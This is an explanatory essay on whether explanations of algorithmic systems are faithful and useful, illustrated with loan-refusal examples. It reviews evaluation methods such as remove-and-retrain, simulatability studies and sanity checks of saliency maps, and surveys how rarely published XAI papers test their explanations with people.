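# Do explanations of algorithmic systems hold up? Tests against how the systems work and how they are used

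## What is promised when an algorithm is called explainable?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is a research field that develops methods for making the outputs of computer models understandable to people. Banks, hospitals, courts and online platforms use such models to score, sort and recommend, and many are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. Financial regulators have also taken up the subject. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, calls explainability essential for accountability, legal compliance and consumer trust, and defines it as "the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human". This definition does not specify what counts as explaining.

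### One refusal, several readings

Suppose a bank's computer turns down a loan application from someone earning £30,000 a year. The bank says it can explain the decision.

The applicant probably expects an explanation to offer advice. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which the bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have granted it had the income been £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The loan officer needs to decide whether to accept or overrule the computer's decision in a particular case. The bank's engineer wants to find faults, such as a program that relies on an accidental pattern in last year's data. The regulator wants to know whether the bank's grounds were lawful.

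An explanation that helps one of these people may not help another. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit officer who receives a list of the 20 most important inputs with a technical score for each. The officer cannot make sense of the scores, and so ignores a program that would have improved the bank's lending. An engineer might have found the same list valuable.

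### Why nobody can simply read the program

The bank's process centres on a model, a trained program that turns inputs into an output such as a score, a label or a text. Each input, such as income or the number of late payments, is called a feature. The model is part of an algorithmic system, which also includes the data, rules, people and organisation that turn the model's output into a decision.

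Some credit models are scorecards, which multiply each feature by a fixed number, called a weight, and add up the results. Anyone with a calculator can redo the sum and see how much income contributed. A scorecard is a readable model, meaning one small or simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation. Researchers call this an "interpretable model".

A neural network also multiplies and adds, but in layers. The first layer combines the features into perhaps hundreds of intermediate numbers, a simple function changes each of those (by turning negative values into zero, for example), and the next layer combines the results again. Large networks have many millions of weights. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets them by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them all in whatever direction reduces the errors on past cases.

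The bank can print out every weight, but reading them would not explain the applicant's score. A single weight deep in the network links two intermediate numbers that have no names, and its effect on the score depends on the values of thousands of other weights. Reading ten million weights at one a second would take almost four months.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, without changing the model. The method may alter the inputs and record how the score changes. It may produce a counterfactual, or an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that the full model and its training data might be a complete explanation, but one that no recipient could understand. Any explanation a person can understand,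 they argue, has to simplify and so is only approximately correct. They add that explanations are almost never unique, so a single decision, such as a refusal, can have many.

### Four claims in one word

"We can explain it" may assert any of the following.

| Claim | What it means for the refused loan | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | The stated reasons are true of what the model computed | The model does not use a feature that the bank named |
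| People understand it | The applicant or loan officer comes away with a correct idea of how the model behaves | Readers cannot predict the model's output for a slightly different application |
| It improves decisions | Loan officers who see explanations judge applications better than those who do not | Both groups make the same mistakes |
| It allows challenge and accountability | An outsider can use it to contest the refusal or hold the bank to its duties | The bank can issue it and still conceal an unlawful ground |

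Faithfulness is the easiest of these to mistake for something else. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and complain that many researchers confuse the two. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank's notice cites "employment stability" when the model contains no such feature. The notice is plausible but false, and the applicant cannot tell. People asked to rate its quality could not tell either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need an explanation of it. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where there are legal consequences, as when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending. Measuring faithfulness is still an open problem, according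 to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

At the other extreme, the bank could send the applicant all 500 weights of a large scorecard. Every number would be correct, but the applicant could do nothing with them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, disputes the common belief that some kinds of model are inherently readable, because a person cannot step through even a simple type of model in reasonable time if it has enough features or rules. The list might still serve accountability, since a regulator's statistician could search it in minutes for a weight on gender.

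An explanation can also be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words a text classifier relied on. Instead, it highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust the classifier when they see highlighted punctuation, and their results improve, even though every highlight gives them false information about the classifier. An experiment that measured only users' performance would correctly find that the explanations helped, but it would not detect that they were false.

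A true, clear explanation can also defeat accountability, because one decision can have many true explanations and a lender can choose among them. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that correctly tells a woman she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. The bank withholds a much shorter counterfactual, also correct, that the model would have approved her had she been a man.

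Even a bank that wants to be honest has to decide what its explanation should be faithful to. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, work through a refusal with four marks against the applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries 2.5, each on its own. An attribution method that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for such cases divides the joint effect evenly, so that history and credit use get 2 points each:

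- missed payments: 3
- credit inquiries: 2.5
- short credit history: 2
- heavy credit use: 2

A notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would take 4 points off the score, more than correcting either listed reason would. If someone had misreported the applicant's credit use, nothing on the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

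One possible repair, ranking each factor by what its removal alone would achieve, fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors rank as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to assert, and that the purpose of the notice must help determine this. This seems right, and it means that an applicant learns rather little from being told only that an explanation "is faithful".

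### The model, the world and the bank

The question itself is also ambiguous. "Why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy", as Martens and colleagues put it, and even specialists in cause and effect confuse them. Models learn associations, so a feature may predict default without having anything to do with its causes.

Lipton gives the example of a hospital model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. The explanation "asthma lowered this patient's risk score" is faithful to the model, but a hospital that took it as a fact about asthma would withhold the treatment that produced the pattern. Credit scoring has a milder version of this problem. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit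 limits without changing their spending. This raises their score but not their ability to repay, so advice that accurately reflects the model can be worthless as financial advice.

An explanation of the model may also leave out the bank's decisions about how to use it. Suppose the model puts an applicant's chance of default at 8%. The bank used to lend to anyone below 10%, but it lowered the limit to 7% the month before the application because it wanted to shrink its loan book. A perfect explanation of the model would show how it produced the 8% but omit the change in the limit, without which the applicant would have received the loan. Algorithmic systems have many such parts outside the model, including business rules, blacklists and staff who can override the score. Explaining a model's outputs also can't settle whether the bank should use the model at all. Mattioli and colleagues object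 to the common argument that a system deserves trust because it is explainable.

### Where the promise came from

Lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit well before they used machine learning. In March 1976 the White House considered amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which then banned credit discrimination only by sex and marital status. The bill added race, religion, age and other grounds, and entitled refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. In the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), a file of the advice to the president, the federal Office of Consumer Affairs argued that lenders who must explain themselves have an incentive to use only relevant criteria. The Senate report, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity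 Act*, also expressed the hope that applicants would learn where their credit fell short.

Both hopes require the reasons to be true, and so do the rules. The official interpretation from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It requires much less to help applicants understand the decision. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and in the CFPB's own example the notice may say just "length of residence". *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) attributes this looseness to such reasons having originated in law, whereas counterfactuals come from computer science.

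Computer scientists were working on explanation in the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN had a substantial explanation component. Systems of its kind could print a trace of the logical steps behind a conclusion, and these traces were faithful by construction. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), they still fell short of what users needed because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. By the 1990s, researchers were trying to extract readable rules from neural networks. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) dates the abbreviation XAI to 2004.

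Lipton's 2016 essay was an early attempt to clarify what "interpretable" means. He complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant by it. He found at least five aims behind the word: trust, the discovery of causes, confidence that a model will carry over to new conditions, information for human decision-makers, and fairness. He also separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, and showed that different kinds of transparency can conflict. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, such as a scorecard, will reach a single solution. But to match a neural network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily processed features that mean nothing to a reader. A neural network can use raw features that people recognise, but its training has no comparable guarantee.

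Lipton thought other goals should sometimes outweigh transparency. Insisting on simple models to gain doctors' trust, for example, might get in the way of better health care. He was warier of post-hoc explanations, because anyone who tunes them to satisfy an audience may end up with "misleading but plausible explanations". University admissions were his human example, since talk of "leadership" or "originality" there had often disguised discrimination. Anyone who calls a model interpretable, he argued, should define the term and give evidence for the claim. He also noted that the published research offered little to people who wanted to contest a decision. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, later went further and argued for readable models instead of black boxes with explanations added.

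Meanwhile DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had made the promise in a large programme called XAI, which it formulated in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) summarise the goal as enabling users to understand, trust and manage artificially intelligent systems. According to Gunning and Aha, users would be able to tell why the system did something, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it and how to correct its errors. Eleven teams built systems. The proposed measures of success covered users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance at a task, whether their trust was appropriate and whether they could correct mistakes. None of these directly measures faithfulness, although a user who can predict what the system will do next has presumably learned something true about it.

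Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation for DARPA, drew on user studies with 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but their performance improved only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting one could make them do worse. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the eleven teams, wrote in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems, which are often hard to dislodge.

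## How can an explanation be tested when nobody knows the true one?

Ideally, a tester would check whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the ground truth, a true account of what the model computed. Usually nobody has that account in readable form. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what was important to the model's output would not need to estimate it.

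Inspecting an explanation by eye does not show whether it is correct. Suppose a model labels a photograph "cow", and the heat map, an attribution drawn over the image in colour, highlights the grass. The model may have relied on the grass, in which case the map has exposed a bad model, or it may have relied on the cow, in which case the map is wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) stress in *Unifying VXAI*, their review of automatic tests of explanations, that a viewer cannot tell these cases apart. A map that highlights the cow could also be wrong, because the model may have relied on the grass while the explanation method merely traced outlines in the image.

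### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that evaluation relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Much of the field still sorts its tests by the three levels they proposed, which differ in how close the test comes to the explanation's real use.

In an application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in their actual work, such as diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well people do when given explanations written by humans. Such trials give direct evidence of usefulness, but they are slow and experts' time is expensive. A human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part in larger numbers. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The tester computes a proxy for quality, such as the size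 of a decision tree, assuming that people follow small trees more easily. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such proxies are most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have supported the assumption.

The levels rank tests of usefulness, with the real application at the top, but the ranking doesn't hold for faithfulness because a false explanation can also help people, like the highlighted punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary classifier. Evidence about what the model computed has to come from the model, so Dembinsky and colleagues want researchers to evaluate faithfulness separately from how well people understand an explanation.

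### What each kind of test can show

Researchers have several ways of working without a full answer key.

| Test | What the tester does | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomising the model | Replaces the trained weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again | An explanation that hardly changes does not depend on what the model learned | Whether the explanation is right about the trained model |
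| Removing features | Blanks out the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures the damage | The model could manage without them | Whether lost information or the oddity of the altered input did the damage |
| Planting a known cause | Builds the data or the model so that one cause drives the output | The method misses a cause that was there | Whether the method works on models that nobody built for a test |
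| Changing an input | Alters one thing, sees whether the output changes and checks whether the explanation mentions it | The explanation omits something that affected the output | Whether the rest of the explanation is true |
| Simulatability | Asks people to predict the model's output on other inputs | People have not learned how the model behaves | Whether the explanation describes the actual computation |
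| Trial with users | Gives explanations to one group and not to another doing the same task | The explanations do not help with that task | Whether they are true, or would help elsewhere |

Randomising a model's weights can show that an explanation method is faulty, but not that its explanations are correct. Passing the test shows only that the explanations depend on the weights in some way, which is a minimum requirement.

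Testers come closest to knowing the true explanation when they plant a cause themselves, provided that the model uses it. For example, a tester might add a small mark to every training photograph of a cow, but the network might still recognise cows by their shape. A heat map that ignored the mark would then be correct. Changing an input avoids this problem because the tester can see whether the change altered the output. This method also suits chatbots because it needs no access to the weights. The tester adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

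Simulatability tests measure how well people understand a model by counting how often they correctly predict its behavior. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two versions. In forward simulation, a participant sees an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different output. People who know the subject can do well at forward simulation without learning anything from the explanation, because a good model is usually right and they can give the right answer themselves. The test therefore needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, and cases where the model errs.

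Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a simpler experiment, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. This mostly measures plausibility. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) reports a survey in which 148 people saw heat maps from three methods for each animal photograph and chose up to two favourites. The organisers hid the methods' names and redrew all the maps in one style, because differences in format had confused people in a pilot. One method won with 1,045 points against 763 and 643. But the respondents had also said which parts of each animal ought to matter, and they tended to prefer maps that highlighted those parts, such as a zebra's stripes or an elephant's trunk. If a network had recognised zebras by the savannah behind them, a map that correctly showed this would have scored badly.

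### Removing what is said to matter

Much of the evidence about attributions comes from removal tests, though researchers still dispute how to run them. If a heat map correctly marks the pixels that led to the answer "cow", then destroying those pixels should lower the model's score for "cow" faster than destroying other pixels.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) made this into a general method in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. The tester divides the image into small squares, nine pixels by nine in the main experiments, and ranks them by the heat map. Starting from the top, the tester overwrites one square after another with random values and records the model's score each time. The heat map's mark is the average drop:

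mark = [(s₀ − s₀) + (s₀ − s₁) + … + (s₀ − s_L)] / (L + 1)

Here s₀ is the score for the untouched image, and s₁ to s_L are the scores after removing one to L squares. If removing two squares lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, the mark is (0 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.3. A ranking that lowered the score only to 0.8 and then to 0.6 would get about 0.13.

The standard objection is that a photograph full of holes is unlike anything in the model's training data. Machine learning relies on new inputs resembling the training data, and a model's output may be arbitrary when they don't. When the score falls, the tester cannot tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar damage caused the drop.

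Hooker and colleagues measured this effect using ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and a standard network that classified 76.68% of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with an average colour, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, so the first network failed largely because the damaged images were unfamiliar.

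Their remedy was to retrain after every removal, a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with an average colour, and make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged training images, five for each version.
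4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. The better the heat map, the further accuracy should fall.

For comparison, they also removed pixels chosen at random and pixels chosen by a simple edge detector. Neither method uses any information about the model.

Three common methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did worse than random removal on all three image collections, whatever share of the pixels was removed. Without retraining, they had seemed to work. Two others, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, beat random removal by a wide margin. Both combine heat maps from 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared values of the maps, while VarGrad takes the variance of the original values. Simply averaging the 15 maps did not beat random removal. Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and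 blanking the rest, but it showed little difference between the methods.

After retraining, the tester is no longer examining the model that the explanation was about. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on a rival way of producing attributions, observes that ROAR indicates which features matter in the dataset more than it indicates which ones a particular model used. Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained model is a different one, but reply that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model as well.

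Retraining a model without a feature is a reasonable test of whether the feature mattered when accuracy falls, but less so when accuracy holds. A bank's data might include postcode and income, which predict default equally well because richer people live in richer postcodes. The bank's model uses only the postcode. A tester removes the postcode and retrains, and the new model does just as well using income. The tester concludes that the postcode was unimportant, although every refusal depended on it. Hooker and colleagues know that duplicated inputs cause this problem, so they test at several levels of removal, and a sudden fall in accuracy will show when the last duplicate has gone. This may reveal that the two features overlap, but a regulator would still not know which one the bank's model had used.

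Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data has a related ambiguity. They generated 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, fitted a linear model, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the informative features began to be removed. They count this as a success for retraining, because the ranking was bad and only the retrained models exposed it. But the formula for the data gives all 16 features a share of the same noise, and a linear model can use the 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other 4. The fitted model very probably did rely on the 12. If so, the fall in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected that reliance, while retraining showed which features carry information about the label.

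ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a heat map traced a bird perfectly, removing the highlighted pixels would leave a bird-shaped hole, from which the retrained network might still recognise the species. This could be one reason some methods did worse than random.

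*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that ROAR is biased in favour of solid patches. On a collection of bird photographs, a retrained network had 62% accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but 5% after a single randomly placed rectangle of the same area was removed. ROAR treats a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, so it would rate the rectangle very highly even though the rectangle contains no information about any model.

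They then blurred heat maps from a range of methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. It improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although some of the differences were small, and a second kind of smoothing improved it in 74. A later variant of the test, designed to reduce such distortions, showed the same pattern. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels that were more scattered. Part of those two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of the patches they remove. Comparing each method with random patches of similar shape would be fairer than comparing it with random pixels.

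### A rule with two sufficient reasons

Removal can mislead even when no input looks strange and the tester knows the full rule. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has high income or high savings, and an applicant has both.

| Income | Savings | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Approve (the applicant) |
| Low | High | Approve |
| High | Low | Approve |
| Low | Low | Refuse |

Lowering either feature alone doesn't change the approval, just as correcting one of two bad factors didn't remove the penalty in the credit example from Shanklin and colleagues. Both features would therefore appear irrelevant in a test that removes one at a time, although they are the only ones the bank uses. Removing both reverses the decision. A tester who removes features cumulatively, as Samek and colleagues do, would see this change but attribute all of it to whichever feature was removed second.

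The tester can also do the opposite, keeping one feature and removing the other. High income alone is enough for approval, so the explanation "approved because of high income" gets the best possible mark when the tester keeps only high income, but the worst possible mark when the tester removes it. Both marks are correct, since high income was sufficient for the approval but not necessary, and the word "because" can mean either.

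Simulatability does better here, if the tester picks the right cases. Someone who believes that income decided the outcome will wrongly predict a refusal for the applicant with low income and high savings, but will get the other three rows right. Someone who believes that neither feature matters will predict approval every time and also get three right, as will someone who has seen no explanation and always guesses "approve". Only a person who understands that either feature is enough for approval will get all four. A score of 75% therefore means nothing unless it is compared with the score of people who saw no explanation.

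This kind of overlap is common. If a network can classify most photographs from a random tenth of their pixels, there must be many sufficient reasons for each of those classifications.

### When the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues studied such conflicts systematically by rewriting eight published criteria of faithfulness in one mathematical form, which specifies the altered inputs, what counts as a favourable response and how to combine the results. They found that the criteria check different things. Some check whether an attribution's numbers match the changes in the model's score, and others check whether altering the named features moves the score. A further group checks whether the score holds up when only the named features remain, or when the tester alters the others.

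To prove that these can conflict, Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four on/off inputs. Its score is 20 when all four are on. Switching off just one input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which. They compared three rival attributions by three criteria, two of which use only the two inputs that an attribution ranks highest.

| Attribution to inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Average squared error in predicting single changes (low is good) | Score lost when only its top two inputs stay on (low is good) | Score lost when its top two inputs go off (high is good) |
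|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does better on one test. Attribution A gives the exact effect of changing any single input, but when only its top two inputs are switched on, the model's score drops from 20 to 1. The model is ordinary in that switching an input on never lowers its score.

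This constructed case proves that the criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, but it doesn't show how often they do so on models in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites relevant experiments by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly with one another. The method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another, and some measures depended strongly on settings that their inventors had not documented.

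Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic tests, and sorted the tests into 41 groups. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several tests and reporting where they disagree, which at least makes it harder for developers to publish only the most flattering result. But if the tests check different claims, averaging their results makes little sense, and the tester has to choose the one that fits the explanation's claim. In the bank's case, a notice meant to help an applicant correct an error needs a test of what would change the decision, and a high score for sufficiency would not help.

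### How often anybody tests

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a professional librarian to search a large publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found some kind of human study in 128, or 0.7% of the original total. Ashley Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

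The 0.7% is better read as a minimum. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "interview", so it did not match "user study", a very common name for this kind of work. The team opened none of the 18,001 papers that the second search left out, and some of those must contain studies that their abstracts describe in other words. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also mention an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users.

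They also note that 13 of the 128 studies did not report how many people took part, and that some relied on two or three experts. Many studies only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation.

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has produced methods faster than ways of judging them. They gathered 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and went beyond titles and abstracts, having a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper.

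| What the papers claim to do | Share of the 617 papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Propose a new measure for evaluation | 17% |
| Include a user study | 11% |
| Define explainability formally | 11% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's more than 12,000 answers, chosen at random, by answering the questions themselves. They agreed with the model on 22 (88%). The sample is small, and an error rate of 12% is as large as the share of papers with user studies. That share was similar at all the conferences, between 9% and 11%, but comparing conferences would not reveal an error that the model made at all of them. The questions also concern what papers claim, so a paper counts among the 56% if it says that it tests faithfulness, whichever test it used and however well. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction,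 where user studies are more common, and a further check of one computer-vision and one language-processing conference put the share with user studies at about 19%.

The two counts cover different sets of papers, so they cannot be combined. Among papers at the main technical conferences, the share that include user studies seems more likely to be roughly 10% to 20% than 0.7%. Most papers that offer people an explanation still present no evidence of how people interpreted it.

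People who use explanation methods are more satisfied with them than one would expect from such figures. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 15 said the methods had helped them significantly and 11 said moderately. Yet 15 of the 34 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, 8 had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and only 4 had run a user study. About 70% of the respondents worked in universities, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. They add that practitioners in earlier research were sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

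The respondents may still be right that the tools helped. Just over half were using explanations to debug or improve a model, and an engineer can test what a doubtful explanation suggests by repairing the suspected fault and seeing whether the errors stop. Only 3 of the 34 were using explanations to comply with regulations. In those cases, the person receiving the explanation is often someone like the refused loan applicant, who cannot change the model and run it again.

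## Do heat maps show what a model relied on?

Heat maps are a popular way to explain models that classify images, particularly in medicine. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) lists studies that used them to explain predictions of tuberculosis from chest X-rays and of anaemia from photographs of the retina. Whether the colours mark what the model relied on depends on how the software computes them.

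### From the score back to the pixels

The simplest heat map records how much the model's score would change if one pixel changed slightly. This rate of change is a gradient. If S is the score for "cow" and x is the list of pixel values, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A value of 3 for a pixel means that a tiny increase in the pixel raises the score by three times that amount. A colour pixel has one such value each for red, green and blue. The original method ignores their signs and keeps the largest, according to a review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

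Software computes all the gradients in one backward pass, from the score through each layer to the pixels. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. Where a unit has done this, a slight change to its input does not affect the score, so the backward pass blocks the gradient. Guided backpropagation, a variant that produces cleaner pictures, also blocks any negative gradient that reaches a ReLU unit.

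The extra rule can reverse a pixel's apparent role. Take a tiny network with two pixels, both equal to 1, and the score

S = 2 × max(0, x₁) − 3 × max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The plain gradient is −1 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, so brightening either pixel would lower the score. Guided backpropagation discards the −3 and returns 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₁ seems to support the class and x₂ seems irrelevant. Wang and colleagues consider guided backpropagation's inability to show negative influence a clear drawback.

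Grad-CAM starts from a later stage of the computation. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter in its last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of numbers showing where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM then works as follows:

1. For each grid Aₖ, compute the gradient of the score with respect to every cell, and average these gradients to get a weight αₖ.
2. Multiply each grid by its weight and add up the grids.
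3. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the result over the image.

In symbols, the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ). It usually looks like a soft blob, so Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. "Gradient × input" multiplies the gradients by the image itself. Integrated Gradients does the same, but first averages the gradients over a series of images running from a blank one to the real one.

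### Destroying the model

In 2018 researchers had many heat-map methods and often chose between them by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that a method should pass before anyone uses it to find faults in a model.

The first test replaces a model's weights with random numbers. The researchers did this to Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps, starting with the layer that produces the scores and continuing until the whole network was random. They recomputed the heat maps at each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. They repeated the procedure on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

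In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the images of digits and clothes, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. They then trained networks to give the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. The networks could do this only by memorising, and they did no better than guessing on new images. If a heat map explains how a model connects digits to their names, it should look different for a network that never learned the connection.

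They compared maps by calculating how similarly two maps ranked the pixels, once with the signs of the pixel values and once without. For the ImageNet photographs, they added two measures of visual structure: SSIM, which compares small patches of two images, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. As a check, they compared real gradient maps with random noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

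| Method | What happened when the weights were randomised | Verdict of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changed substantially | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | The map stayed almost the same | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The map stayed almost the same | Fails |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | The signs became unrelated to the original almost at once, but the outline of the object stayed visible | Mixed |

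The label test gave a similar result. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The guided backpropagation map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map from the same network with completely random weights.

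According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), Kindermans and others shifted every input by a constant in a way that left the network's output unchanged, but some heat maps still changed. Heat maps can also fail in the opposite way, by staying the same when the model has lost everything it learned.

### Why a map of a random network can look right

Edge detectors are image-processing tools that highlight sharp changes in brightness. They require no model or training, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that their output looks strikingly like some heat maps. A photograph of a bird usually has its sharpest edges around the bird, so someone who sees that outline next to the label "bird" is likely to take it as a sensible explanation.

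A calculation for a very simple network suggests how edges get into the maps. The network slides one filter, three pixels by three, over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding results are positive. In an even area such as clear sky, this pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same value. At the boundary between sky and bird, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. This happens with random weights as well as trained ones. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may hold in deeper networks, but do not prove it.

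Multiplying the gradients by the image makes an MNIST digit's shape appear in the heat map even if the gradients are random. The image's background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there too.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication. When they randomised an image network, the SSIM between old and new maps was about half as high without the multiplication. When they randomised a text model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the maps lost their resemblance to the originals either way. A text model represents each word by many numbers, and adding up their separate scores makes positive and negative values cancel. So a method that seems insensitive to the model on photographs can be quite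 sensitive to it on text.

### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that a map should depend on the model, but argue that the choice of images biased the results. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. Any network that responds to the picture at all must respond to the digit, so correct maps of a random network and a trained one may look alike.

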